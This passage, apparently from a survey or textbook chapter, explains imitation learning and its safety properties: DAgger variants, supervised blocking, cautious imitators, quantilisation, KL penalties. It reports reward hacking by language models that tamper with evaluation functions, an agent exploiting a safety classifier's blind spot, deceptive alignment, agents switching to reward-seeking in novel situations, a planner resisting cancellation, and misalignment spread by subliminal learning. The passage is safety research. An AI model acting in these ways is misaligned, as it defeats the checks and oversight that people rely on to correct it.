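Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed a further problem in 2021. When a demonstration gives the year a school opened, that year is good evidence about the school because a well-informed person wrote it. The student learns to rely on such evidence, then treats a year it has just invented the same way and may go on to describe the events surrounding the opening. Ortega and colleagues argued that a model should treat its own output as an action, which is not evidence about the world. It can learn to do so if the demonstrator supplies the right continuation after the model's own output, much as in DAgger.

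Later experiments support the basic concern. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share that relied on facts the model did not already know. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. The same year, Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. When those answers were "I don't know", the model tended to give that answer too. The harm therefore comes from demonstrations that do not match what the student knows, and engineers can reduce it by testing the student's knowledge before choosing the demonstrations.

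Correcting the student on its own text does not remove the mismatch. A teacher that gives the correct year a high probability gives a low probability both to a wrong year and to "I don't know", so on-policy distillation penalises the student for either answer. The teacher's probabilities determine which penalty is larger, regardless of what the student has learned.

Reinforcement learning can be better than imitation for training a model to say "I don't know", but only if wrong answers score lower than that response. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake earns −1, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. R1-Zero's accuracy reward did not distinguish mistakes from admissions of ignorance, so a guess could never score worse than "I don't know".

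## Harm during learning and how a demonstrator can prevent it

A language model that guesses wrongly in training harms nobody, but a helicopter that tries the wrong control can crash. Random exploration takes no account of the danger. In their survey of safer alternatives, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to use outside knowledge:

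- *A safer starting policy.* The designer uses examples or earlier experience to set up the agent, which then explores as usual.
- *A policy derived from demonstrations.* The program learns a model of the environment from recordings and works out a policy offline.
- *Advice during learning.* A teacher suggests or takes actions while the agent practises.

The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition used the first approach, starting an evolutionary search from networks that cloned error-free policies. With this approach, later exploration can still lead to states where the initial knowledge doesn't help. A policy derived from demonstrations has a similar gap in situations the recordings don't cover, and García and Fernández suggest filling it with advice.

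An agent that can get advice must decide when to ask for it. In 1997, Clouse had the agent ask for help when its value estimates for all the available actions were nearly equal. This works badly in a maze, where the true values are nearly equal almost everywhere because a wrong step is easy to undo. García and Fernández had earlier tried having the agent ask whenever it was more than a set distance from any familiar state. That could be too late to prevent damage, so their next version made the agent more likely to follow the teacher as the distance grew.

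### Learning without deliberate exploration

Some reinforcement learning algorithms with strong guarantees steer the agent towards states it can't yet predict. For a helicopter, some of these states end in a crash. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) report that their first crash happened when a human pilot explored this way, moving the control sticks through their full range. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

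They prove that a learner with demonstrations can do without such exploration. Their procedure is the one behind the helicopter flights described earlier, which adds each flight that falls short of the pilot's performance to the model's data. With probability at least 1 − δ, it ends with a policy π that satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_E) − α

where α is the allowed shortfall. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the horizon, the largest reward and the size of the problem.

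The pilot's flights make the model accurate along the pilot's usual path, so the model predicts the pilot's total reward correctly. The learner's policy is the best one for the model, so its predicted reward is at least as high. If the policy does much worse in reality, the model must be wrong about something the policy often encounters. The failed flight supplies data on that error, and the model can have only a limited number of such errors.

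The proof assumes that the designer knows the reward and everything else about the task except its dynamics, and that the learner can restart as often as necessary. It also assumes that either the states and actions are finite in number, or the next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus noise. The demonstrator need not be good, since the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's performance.

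For a problem with 10 states, two actions, 10 steps and rewards of up to 1, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrated runs to get within 1 of the demonstrator's total reward with 95% confidence. The theorem therefore helps explain why the procedure works, but it is not useful for planning an experiment.

It also limits how many tests fail but not how badly they fail, and a crash counts as a failed test. Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that policies designed to perform well tend to be gentler than ones designed to explore. None of the many dozens of policies they had flown jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did.

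### Leaving the exploration to people

People can also explore on the agent's behalf. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested this in a simulated arena with no walls, where the agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Training went as follows:

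1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to cover it thoroughly but stay safe. They produced about 15,000 recordings.
2. A network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after a series of actions, which turned it into a simulator.
3. One contractor watched clips generated by this simulator and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad the situation was at every moment. This took ten hours, and a second network learned to predict the curves.
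4. In the arena, the agent used the two networks to compare 128 random plans of 100 actions. It carried out the first 50 actions of the best plan, then planned again.

The full process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need recordings of falls to learn to avoid them.

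The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the method required 170 hours of human work. It shifts much of the remaining danger from the agent to the people who explore for it. That is an improvement if they are more careful than an untrained agent, but on a real cliff their falls would matter most. The contractors had no special incentive to avoid falling, so they could probably fall much less often.

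### Sharing control

DAgger lets a partly trained policy act during training. Even when the demonstrator takes some of the actions, DAgger chooses at random who acts at each step, so the imitator may be in control when a mistake would do the most harm. Later versions use a test to decide who acts.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a second network to predict whether the imitator is about to make a large error. Their method, SafeDAgger, counts a state as unsafe if

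(π(s) − π_E(s))² > τ

where π(s) and π_E(s) are the imitator's and the demonstrator's steering. They set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The demonstrator drives whenever the network predicts an unsafe state, and only those states go into the training data. The demonstrator doesn't have to label any others.

The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. A cloned policy drove poorly alone. When the error predictor could hand control to the demonstrator, the policy completed the test without a fault. The demonstrator drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the imitator drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training images.

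The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over instantly, which a person can't. In one extra run, the network predicted errors a second in advance, and Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend. This result is encouraging, but one run without a human driver is weak evidence that people could take over in time.

The danger of a disagreement also depends on the situation, not only on its size. The same steering error might be harmless on an empty road and disastrous beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a second condition. It trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs vary, a quantity called doubt. The imitator acts only if its average action is close to the demonstrator's and its doubt is low.

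Suppose the demonstrator would steer 0.1 at an unfamiliar bend, while five of the imitator's networks output −0.4 and the other five output 0.6. Their average equals the demonstrator's action, so a test that checked only the error would let the imitator drive. But the variance of the outputs is 0.25, a clear sign that the average matches the demonstrator's action by luck.

The argument for using doubt is that demonstrators avoid danger, so a state unlike any in the demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues report that using both conditions on a simulated running robot made training safer and produced a better final policy. However, doubt may be low on a patch of black ice that looks like ordinary road. Comparing the learner's action with the demonstrator's also requires frequent queries. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses this method as a baseline, describes a demonstrator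 that supplies an action at every step.

Frequent switching of control is a particular problem for human demonstrators. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver whose commands only sometimes take effect may perceive a delay in the controls and start to overcorrect. Switching between two policies that are each stable can even produce unstable behavior. HG-DAgger therefore uses the human takeovers described earlier, in which the supervisor keeps full control until handing it back.

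Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In the tests with a real car, the obstacles were simulated, and a second person sat ready to prevent an accident. The driver turned the steering wheel to take control and pressed a button to return it. Every method started from a policy cloned on 10,000 labelled decisions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

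In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster than those from DAgger or cloning, with fewer collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell from 85% to 44%. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay spoiled the labels, which is plausible, but they did not measure label quality separately. HG-DAgger needed fewer labels in its last round because the policy rarely drove into unsafe situations.

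| Method | What decides who is in control | What the demonstrator has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger | A coin toss | Label every state |
| SafeDAgger | A network that predicts the imitator's error | Take over when the network predicts a large error |
| EnsembleDAgger | The imitator's doubt and its distance from the demonstrator's action | Supply an action at nearly every step |
| HG-DAgger | The human supervisor | Watch throughout and take over when necessary |

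The safety of human-gated control depends on the supervisor's reactions, and the supervisor must pay constant attention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to reduce this work on real robots by training a separate agent to decide when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control. A person remains as a safety backup.

### Learning which actions to block

A supervisor can also prevent accidents by vetoing dangerous actions, without demonstrating the task. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watches a reinforcement learning agent and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect. The agent receives a penalty for choosing the catastrophic action. A classifier trained to copy the person's decisions then takes over the supervision permanently.

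The team chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. One of the researchers supervised each agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The classifier then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

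Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to get. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It waited in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The classifier had apparently not learned to recognise danger there. In effect, the agent's exploration worked as a search for the classifier's mistakes, and the reward reinforced exploiting the one it found.

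The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This is a fiftyfold reduction from the unsupervised rate of 0.005, but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Penalties without blocking never reduced the rate of catastrophes to zero. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet the agent kept returning to the forbidden zone. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the team froze the agent's weights, the agent attempted far fewer catastrophes, and none if it always took its most probable action. The likely cause is forgetting. An agent that avoids the zone gets no new experience of the penalty, so further training gradually erases what it learned.

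Human time is the main obstacle to using this method on harder tasks. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time per decision, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of decisions the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

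Two of the safeguards therefore conflict. A policy cloned from careful people attempts fewer dangerous actions, but a classifier needs examples of such attempts to learn from. Cloning alone isn't enough, because later training on reward can bring back dangerous behaviour.

Blocking also works only if the supervisor notices the danger in time to prevent a catastrophe. Evans notes in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* that it may be too late once a truck is speeding on a slippery road. He suggests that supervisors block actions well before they become dangerous, which allows for slow reactions and may also give the classifier a simpler rule to learn.

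### A cautious imitator

The methods described so far rely on learned predictors or human attention to detect danger, neither of which provides a guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee for an imitator that asks for help whenever plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. The imitator is never reset, so the proof covers tasks where a mistake is permanent.

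The imitator begins with a list of possible demonstrator policies, or models, and a prior weight w(π) for each. It then repeats four steps:

1. Update the weight of each model by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability that the model gave to each action the demonstrator has taken.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
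3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose two models remain. One gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower probability for each direction, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.2, and it queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the models instead gave left probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the lower probability for each direction would be 0.1, and the imitator would query with probability 0.8.

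As the demonstrator's answers rule out models, the remaining ones agree more and queries become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t, |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true model, then

E[ θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the query probability must shrink towards zero. The probability that step 2 ever discards the true model is at most α/w.

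The safety result concerns any bad event B that could happen within t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator made every decision, and let x = t²s/(27p). The probability that B happens under the imitator, while the true model is never discarded, is at most

t²s / [ log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)) ]³

Events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the imitator, and the bound goes to zero as p does. The result covers events of any severity, whereas earlier guarantees needed a limit on how bad an outcome could be. It assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

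The published bound is far too weak to certify a real system. With two actions, ten steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, it drops below 1 only if p is under about 10⁻⁹⁹⁴. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound on short runs. While the true model is on the list, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, and the chance of a query adds at most the demonstrator's probability again. Each step therefore at most doubles the probability, so ten steps multiply it by at most 1,024. The published bound is tighter only for extremely long runs.

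Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a fictional travel agency, where the demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator's habits.

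Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries per run and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of those. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator can evidently perform far better than its guarantee.

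But the test was favourable, because the list was certain to include the demonstrator's exact policy. All the proofs about the imitator's safety rely on the same assumption. If the true policy is missing, the demonstrator's answers may eventually leave only models that agree on something false, and the imitator will then act on it without asking. The researchers acknowledge that a computer model of a real person will never match that person exactly. The designer must also set α well below the true model's prior weight, which is usually unknown.

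### Stopping when the environment has changed

The cautious imitator needs a demonstrator who is always available to answer. Without one, an imitator can stop instead, as in the method of Goel and colleagues described earlier. It stops when policies that all fit the original demonstrations disagree, because the demonstrations then don't determine what to do.

The program chooses which policies to compare so that the imitator seldom stops too late, whichever policy is the demonstrator's. With a million candidate policies, 20,000 demonstrations and at most 140 comparison policies are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the imitator stops in no more than 10% of runs in the original environment. With 200,000 state-only recordings from the new environment, the extra cost before stopping is at most about 17% of the largest possible total.

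If the demonstrator chooses at random among actions, the program should not stop just because two policies differ slightly. Instead, it adds up the differences over the run and stops when the total passes a limit. This takes more data. Goel and colleagues prove that any method that outputs one of the candidate policies then needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, where ε is the allowed error. Their method needs about 1/ε² when the demonstrator is deterministic.

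The limit on stopping applies only to the original environment. In the new environment, the imitator could stop at the first decision of every run and still satisfy the guarantee. The method also requires earlier recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, so it suits planned changes, such as a move to another city, better than sudden ones, such as a snowstorm.

### When cloning causes its harm

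Plain cloning needs none of these safeguards during training, but its failures come after training, as in the kart example, when nobody may be ready to take over.

If the kart had fallen as often throughout its 14 practice laps with DAgger as it did after cloning, it would have fallen about 50 times. The cloned kart would reach that total after 14 laps of ordinary use and keep falling at the same rate.

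Fifty crashes on a road would be unacceptable in either case, but a safety driver can prevent most of them during training. A supervisor can also stay with a cloned policy after deployment, as in SafeDAgger's racing test, where the demonstrator took over for 7 to 11% of the driving. The policy will keep needing that help unless its engineers add the corrections to the training data, which turns cloning into interactive imitation.

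## How safe the finished imitator is

Few finished imitators will have a supervisor ready to take over, so it matters how they fail when left alone. The cloned kart fell off the track because it encountered images it had not learned to handle, and nothing in its training favoured falling. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, circled its lagoon skilfully because its training had rewarded doing so. Some AI safety researchers see this difference as a reason to prefer imitation, especially for systems more capable than people.

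### The case for imitation

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour the designer never imagined. If the reward has a flaw, a more capable learner is more likely to find it. A cloned policy has no written reward to exploit. It is trained only to make the demonstrator's actions more probable, so training does not reinforce a trick that no demonstrator used. This argument is weaker for inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation, which optimise a learned score that can have its own flaws.

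In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano adds that an imitator that fails to learn the intended behaviour "is unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal". Christiano expects the main difficulty with imitation to be getting the best performance out of a capable system, whereas with most approaches the worry is that a system will stop behaving as intended as it becomes more capable.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the most extreme harm, an imitator taking control of humanity and letting it die out. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. Such an imitator would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, and training to imitate people pushes strongly against it. The argument is little reassurance about ordinary accidents. Cloned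 cars have hit parked vans in simulation, although this is also a poor imitation of their drivers.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested language models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. Both models start from the same pretrained base, but R1-Zero learned to reason from reward alone. The difference supports the case against reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because DeepSeek-V3 also had some reinforcement learning after its fine-tuning.

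Reward hacking is not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never hacked the reward in the same tests, and closing off the shortcuts cut the rate by 87.7% without making models worse at the tasks. But models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more shortcuts on harder versions. Thaman suggests that these models' training suppresses hacking only when they can find an honest solution. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points.

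### When the closest copy is useless

Christiano also argues, in *Against mimicry*, that copying people is a seriously flawed route to safe AI. A machine can rarely match a person exactly, and its closest imitation may be worse than doing the task competently in a different way.

Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot always succeeds slowly, an observer can tell it from the person every time. An observer who sees each of them equally often is right at most 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, because the person's own failures look the same.

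The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's gives the same ranking. It is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot with any chance of succeeding slowly, because the person never succeeds slowly. Both measures therefore rank the robot that always fails as the best imitation of this competent person.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person adapt to the robot. As in adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to tell the two apart and the robot learns to pass as the person. The person also tries to pass as the robot while still completing the task, and so learns to stack the blocks slowly. The robot gets no reward for its effects on the world, so the person alone decides how to achieve the goal.

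The robot can learn from a person only what both can do in ways that look alike. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the person can't teach it to cross a room, although each can cross it alone. The person also has to work out which differences the classifier uses to tell them apart. In a video game example from Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the classifier learns that any player who collects a star is human. An agent that can't learn to collect stars may keep trying and end up with very few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as the person. The person can solve this by not collecting stars, but the differences that a large neural network relies on may be much harder to find.

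### Copying a planner without its limits

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a different worry. People plan, so a good imitator of people will probably learn to plan too. But it may not learn exactly the same process. A person might look only a few weeks ahead, or stop once a result is good enough, while the imitator might learn to plan without those limits.

An office manager who wants to avoid running out of paper orders one spare box. A planner that pursued the same aim without limit would keep ordering, and might resist anyone who tried to cancel the orders. Krueger worries that an imitator could learn to plan this way, because planning without limits may be simpler to describe than human planning, and training tends to favour simple explanations. But Krueger is uncertain how much this matters, because small errors in copying a person could be harmless, and designers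 might choose a kind of model that can't easily learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the demonstrations are evidence against unlimited planning. Real office managers stop at one box, so a model that predicts endless orders will fit the recordings badly, and training will correct it. No person, in any context, has behaved like a planner that takes over the world to secure its paper supply. A model could use human planning in most situations and unlimited planning in a few, but that would be more complicated than using human planning throughout.

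This reply is strong for an imitator that has finished learning from varied data, but weaker for a network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns when people stop. It also depends on the recordings including situations where the limits matter. If every recorded task ends within an hour, a planner that looks a day ahead and one that looks a century ahead may fit the data almost equally well.

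### The demonstrator's ability as a ceiling

An imitator with all the right limits may still perform too poorly to compete with other systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that a perfect imitator can be faster and more consistent than its demonstrator but otherwise performs only as well. It adds that only people who can do a task can demonstrate it, while less skilled people can often judge the result. Much of a person's thinking also leaves little trace in their actions. If a scientist solves a problem by remembering a similar one from another field, a recording of their work shows the solution but not the comparison that led to it.

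Leike and colleagues conclude that imitation is unlikely to remain competitive in the longer term. This affects safety because developers who want an agent to outperform its demonstrator have a strong incentive to add a reward, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

One way to raise the ceiling is to improve the demonstrator. In the scheme that Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls imitative amplification, training repeats three steps:

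1. A person answers questions with help from the current model.
2. The model learns to imitate the answers that the person gives with this help.
3. The person answers harder questions with help from the improved model.

Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person could ask the model for the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops store them, then combine the answers. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by training its network to copy a search that used the same network, although no person was involved and the search relied on the rules of Go.

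The scheme assumes that people can break difficult tasks into parts that they or the model can already handle. Hubinger notes that it would fall short if some tasks need insights that can't be reached by answering smaller questions. Mistakes might also build up from one round to the next. Christiano thinks the approach could go far beyond human ability, but calls it a big open question whether it can use all of an AI system's abilities.

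### What the training objective leaves open

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a model trained to imitate is actually trying to imitate. Hubinger separates the question of *outer alignment*, whether people would like a model that truly pursued its training objective, from that of *inner alignment*, whether training will produce such a model. Copying careful, well-meaning people is a good answer to the outer question but doesn't settle the inner one.

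A model that simply predicts what a person would do has the same training loss as one that has its own goal and gives the same answers during training because it expects this to let it pursue that goal later. The second possibility is called *deceptive alignment*. Similarly, the car that braked only when the brake light was on looked as good on recordings as one that braked for pedestrians. But a deceptively aligned model behaves well deliberately, so it may also pass tests designed to catch it.

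Hubinger suggests having a person inspect the model regularly during training, with help from an earlier version of it. Checking how the model chooses its outputs may be easier than looking for deception directly. A safe imitator would choose outputs because they are close to what a person would do, not because of their consequences. Hubinger warns that a model that has already become deceptive might hide this from the inspector.

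Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that cloning would produce a deceptive model. First, a hidden planner would have to predict that its outputs can affect the world later. When a model learns from fixed recordings, its outputs don't change what it sees next, so training gives it no evidence for that prediction. Second, the model would need a part that predicts people accurately. During training, the planner would be useful only for passing those predictions on, which requires no planning. Further training would then tend to repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful. They acknowledge that the second argument is not decisive.

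The first reason is weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and use such models. It also applies much better to cloning than to DAgger, adversarial imitation or on-policy distillation, where the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next. Both reasons make deception less likely in a plain imitator, but neither gives developers a way to check whether a particular model is deceptive.

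### Quantilisation

Some methods use a reward to improve on the demonstrator while limiting how far the agent can depart from the demonstrator's behaviour. Taylor's *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, is one of the simplest. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.)

The designer starts with a base distribution γ, such as the probability that a person would take each action. A program ranks the actions by expected reward, and the agent picks at random from the top fraction q. Apart from a small adjustment at the boundary, its probability of taking action a is

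P(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Suppose a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, and the agent chooses from the top 1%. Even if the flawed reward ranks every disastrous action at the very top, the probability of disaster is at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time. The same factor of 100 limits the expected cost of any kind of harm, and MIRI reports that no other strategy with this limit on cost does better.

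A simple way to get a similar limit is to draw 100 actions from a cloned policy and carry out the one with the highest score. The chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most 100 times the chance for a single draw.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and discusses where a trusted heap could come from. People's actions are a natural source, but people make mistakes. If the demonstrator makes a harmful mistake 2% of the time and the reward doesn't penalise it, choosing from the top 1% of actions gives no protection, because every action in the top 1% could be that mistake. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that the designer's reward covers the mistakes the demonstrator often makes. The assumption is reasonable because people are more likely to think of frequent mistakes than rare ones.

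Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a person with a one-in-a-million risk each time has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. For an agent with up to 100 times that risk per decision, the chance could be as high as 63%. Choosing a whole plan at once doesn't help in this case, because the limit is then 100 times the person's 1%, which is 100%. Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

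The limit applies to success as well as harm. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does, so its imitation of a person will usually get them wrong. If the imitation solves one puzzle in a million, an agent that picks from its top 1% can solve at most one in 10,000. Quantilisation therefore needs a base policy that is already fairly good at the task.

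### KL penalties as a safety device

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. It helped AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent keep useful skills, and it can also discourage an agent from finding strange ways to earn reward. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, any chance of the agent taking it makes the KL divergence from the base policy infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules that action out.

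Actions that are merely unlikely get much less protection. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability p and the new policy does so with probability x. The divergence is then at least

x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

An agent that picks from the top 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most one in 10,000. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could raise the same risk to 38%, and one with a limit of 10 nats could raise it to 76%. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so all of the permitted divergence can come from making a single bad outcome more likely.

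The base policy is also only a model of the people it copies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted operator would never delete a company's backups, but a cloned policy gives this a probability of one in 1,000 because the demonstrations don't rule it out. By the usual measure, the clone is an excellent imitation, since the operator's divergence from it is only 0.001. An agent that acts exactly like the clone incurs no penalty for diverging from it, but the agent sometimes deletes the backups, so its divergence from the operator is infinite.

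They argue that the problem is worst in new situations, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. For each explanation, there is an alternative that predicts the same behaviour until some new event occurs and reward-seeking from then on. Recordings from before the event fit both equally well, so their relative weights don't change until then. If the alternative takes 20 extra bits to describe, its weight is at least about a millionth of the original's.

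The agent can exploit this by waiting for an unprecedented event and then switching to seeking reward. The switch incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long the agent goes on seeking reward. More demonstrations do little to prevent this, because the agent only needs an event that is simple to describe and has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that as time passes, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

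No computer could run this ideal imitator, so the team tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second program rewarded each reply according to how positive it sounded. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, and a hard limit kept the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

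The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, when the agent had to make silence likely. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the teachers, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

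A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence did not make silence less frequent. A small divergence per token therefore gives little assurance of safety in a long conversation, because the agent can use up the total on one early switch in behaviour.

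The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't demonstrate the dangerous behaviour that the theory predicts. It also involves only one base model and seven training runs, one of which the team discarded because the agent had not learned well enough.

They propose replacing the base policy with the cautious imitator described earlier. As long as the imitator's plausible models include the true one, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. Actions the demonstrator would never take stay forbidden, even in new situations.

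When the plausible models disagree, the limit may not allow any action, and then the agent has to ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. Even with one, a policy could still use its whole allowance on one bad outcome, so the designer needs a tight limit as well as a trustworthy base policy.

### What demonstrations can carry unnoticed

Staying close to a demonstrator is safe only if the demonstrations teach what they appear to teach. Two findings from 2025 show that a language model can learn much more from its fine-tuning data than a person reading that data would notice.

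Cloud and colleagues called the first *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. Harmful traits could also spread this way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's solutions to mathematics problems gave misaligned answers to about 10% of unrelated questions, even though a filter had removed incorrect and suspicious solutions. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

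*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, which trains only a few added weights. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all the weights. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so it is unclear whether the explanation applies to the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable.

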